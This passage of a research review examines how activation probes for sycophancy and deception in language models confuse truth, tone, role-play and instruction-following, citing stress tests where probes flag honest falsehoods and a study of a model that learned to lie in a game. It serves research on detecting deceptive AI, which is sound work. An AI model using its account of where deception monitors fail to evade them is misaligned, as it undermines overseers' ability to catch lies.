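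The study also does not separate sincere from insincere praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that praise, unlike arithmetic, has no objective standard, and they treat all praise in their data as sycophantic. The direction may thus represent praise of any kind, deserved or not. In their follow-up on excessive praise, they labeled 1,000 replies as containing warranted or excessive praise. Their scoring method matched human labels with an AUROC of 0.919, against 0.700 for GPT-5.4 as a judge. They did not examine activations, but someone could now compare activations for warranted and excessive replies that contain equally strong praise, which would hold the pleasantness of the wording roughly constant.

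### Honest falsehoods and deception probes

Crossed stimuli can also expose a fault in a detector that somebody has already built. For *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues tested two deception probes from earlier work on Llama 3.3-70B. One had learned from instructions to complete a fact honestly or deceptively, and the other from characters with a reason to lie. In such data, the deceptive replies are mostly false and the honest ones mostly true, which leaves two cells empty:

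| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| No intent to deceive | Training data | Stress tests |
| Intent to deceive | Missing | Training data |

The stress tests fill the cell for false statements made without intent to deceive. In one, the model plays a game called Wrong Answers Only and describes the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines. In another, an actor rehearsing a scene recites a student's excuse that a grandmother needed urgent surgery. Anything a deception detector flags in these tests is therefore a false positive.

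| Honest task | Probe trained on instructions | Probe trained on role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong-answers game, counterfactual, recital | 87-100% | 87-100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% | Below 36% |

This can happen because the training groups contain no honest falsehoods. If D is the effect of intent, F is the effect of falsehood, and the two don't interact, the difference in means is 2D + 2F. The projection of an honest falsehood onto that difference, measured from the midpoint of the training groups, has the same sign as |F|² - |D|². It is therefore on the deceptive side whenever falsehood affects the activations more than intent does. Falsehood may not be the only cause, since role-play and irony also changed in these tests.

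The low rates are only partly reassuring. In the printed example of the alien test, the alien calls Russia the largest country on Earth, which is true. If many of the alien's statements were true, the test gave the probes few honest falsehoods. The paraphrase and translation examples surround the lie with honest comments such as "Here's a paraphrased version," so averaging the probe's score over the whole reply would dilute the lie's effect. This would not happen with the recital, which contains only the lie.

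Every text in the tests is honest, so the results also cannot show whether the probes would still score real lies higher than honest texts. A new format could raise all the scores, pushing honest texts over the cutoff even though lies would still score higher. Testing the probes on new lies in the same formats would show whether this is the case or whether the probes no longer separate lies from honest texts.

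The researchers name negative sentiment as something that might trigger deception probes, but none of their tests varies it while holding the rest constant. In the wrong-answers game, the probes flagged the answer about dancing vines even though it was cheerful, so unpleasant tone cannot be the only trigger. Measuring its contribution would require rude truths and polite lies in the same format.

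### Tests that set truth against a confound

Von Klinski and colleagues ran a larger set of stress tests with eight earlier probes. Besides the role-play test described earlier, they built three sets in which the truth goes with the opposite of what a probe might be tracking:

- *Likelihood:* earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
- *Persona belief:* the model plays a character who privately believes something false but has no instruction to say so.
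- *Compliance:* the user asks for 7+6 in square brackets. The correct answer breaks the instruction, "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, "[11]".

A probe that tracks the confound will score these texts backwards. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on data that included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. The same method would work for tone, using a set in which every lie is polite and every truth is rude, but von Klinski and colleagues did not build such a set.

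Such a set is easier to write than a crossed one because it needs only two cells, but it is less informative. A probe that fails might track the confound alone or a mix of the confound and truth, and measuring how much of each it contains requires the other two cells.

Crossing truth with grammatical form gives a more encouraging result. Jayabahu describes 2024 work in which a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements combined a part that tracked truth in general with a part that depended on whether the statement was affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements separated the two. Jayabahu also found that probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions did not consistently rank actual lies above truths in a game where the model had learned to lie.

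### Six kind and cruel pairs

A small experiment posted on an online forum tried to separate kindness from assertiveness. Its author built a direction for "pro-human values" in OLMo-3-32B from 135 pairs of responses, then worried that the kinder response was usually also the more active one. In six new pairs, both responses were equally assertive. In one pair, for example, both speakers confront a problem directly, but one treats people respectfully and the other humiliates them in public.

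The direction scored the kind version higher in all six pairs, which would happen by chance one time in 64. The average gap was 0.72 times as large as in the original pairs. This suggests that the direction contains more than assertiveness, but six pairs are very few, and they do not separate kindness from valence. Respect and humiliation differ in both, so a direction that tracked only good versus bad would also have ranked all six correctly.

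After a sentiment direction was removed, the resulting vector had a cosine of almost 0 with a separate valence direction. This makes a simple valence explanation less likely, though removing a single axis can leave some valence behind.

The estimates also depended on the method. The author used logistic regression, which finds the direction that best predicts the label. A difference in means and a third standard method, applied to the same pairs, gave directions with cosines of about 0.40 to 0.44 with the logistic regression direction. Some of this difference comes from random error, and some from logistic regression weighting features differently than a difference in means does. But the difference is too large for all three methods to have isolated the same concept.

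### Tone crossed with manipulation or deception

A search of 2026 preprints found no study that crosses tone with manipulation or deception and records activations, though one could exist on a blog or forum. The chatbot experiment that independently varied agreement and compliments measured people's trust, not the model's activations.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* separates tone from content in training data, and it too measures only behavior. In its experiments, reinforcement learning that rewarded empathy weakened factual recall and honesty about the user's beliefs, but much of the harm from fine-tuning had causes other than empathy. A finding about one way of making a model warm may therefore not apply to another.

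*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses stimuli close to those a two-by-two design needs. Its language models play a social deduction game, in which some players have to hide who they are. A rewriter changes how politely a player speaks while trying to keep the strategic content the same. Two members of the team checked 52 items, which were 13 remarks each written at four levels of politeness. They agreed well on which kind of politeness each item showed (a kappa of 0.77) but hardly at all on whether it had kept its meaning (0.14), because one of them reported far more losses of meaning than the other.

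That gap matters for anyone who plans to write a polite version of a manipulative remark, because readers can confirm that the tone has changed and still disagree about whether the remark is manipulative. The rewriter also skipped the remarks most likely to be lies in a game of hidden roles, which are players' claims about their own roles. It skipped them because they give little offense that politeness could soften.

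*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) contains the closest match to polite hostility. One task in its 1,592-question benchmark is to classify a remark as genuine politeness, mock politeness or overt impoliteness. These categories fill three of the four cells that cross polite wording with hostile intent. The missing cell is rude wording without hostile intent, such as teasing between friends. The benchmark tests whether models understand the remarks, but a researcher could also run the texts through an open-weight model and compare the activations for mock and genuine politeness. Both use polite wording, so a rude tone could not explain any difference.
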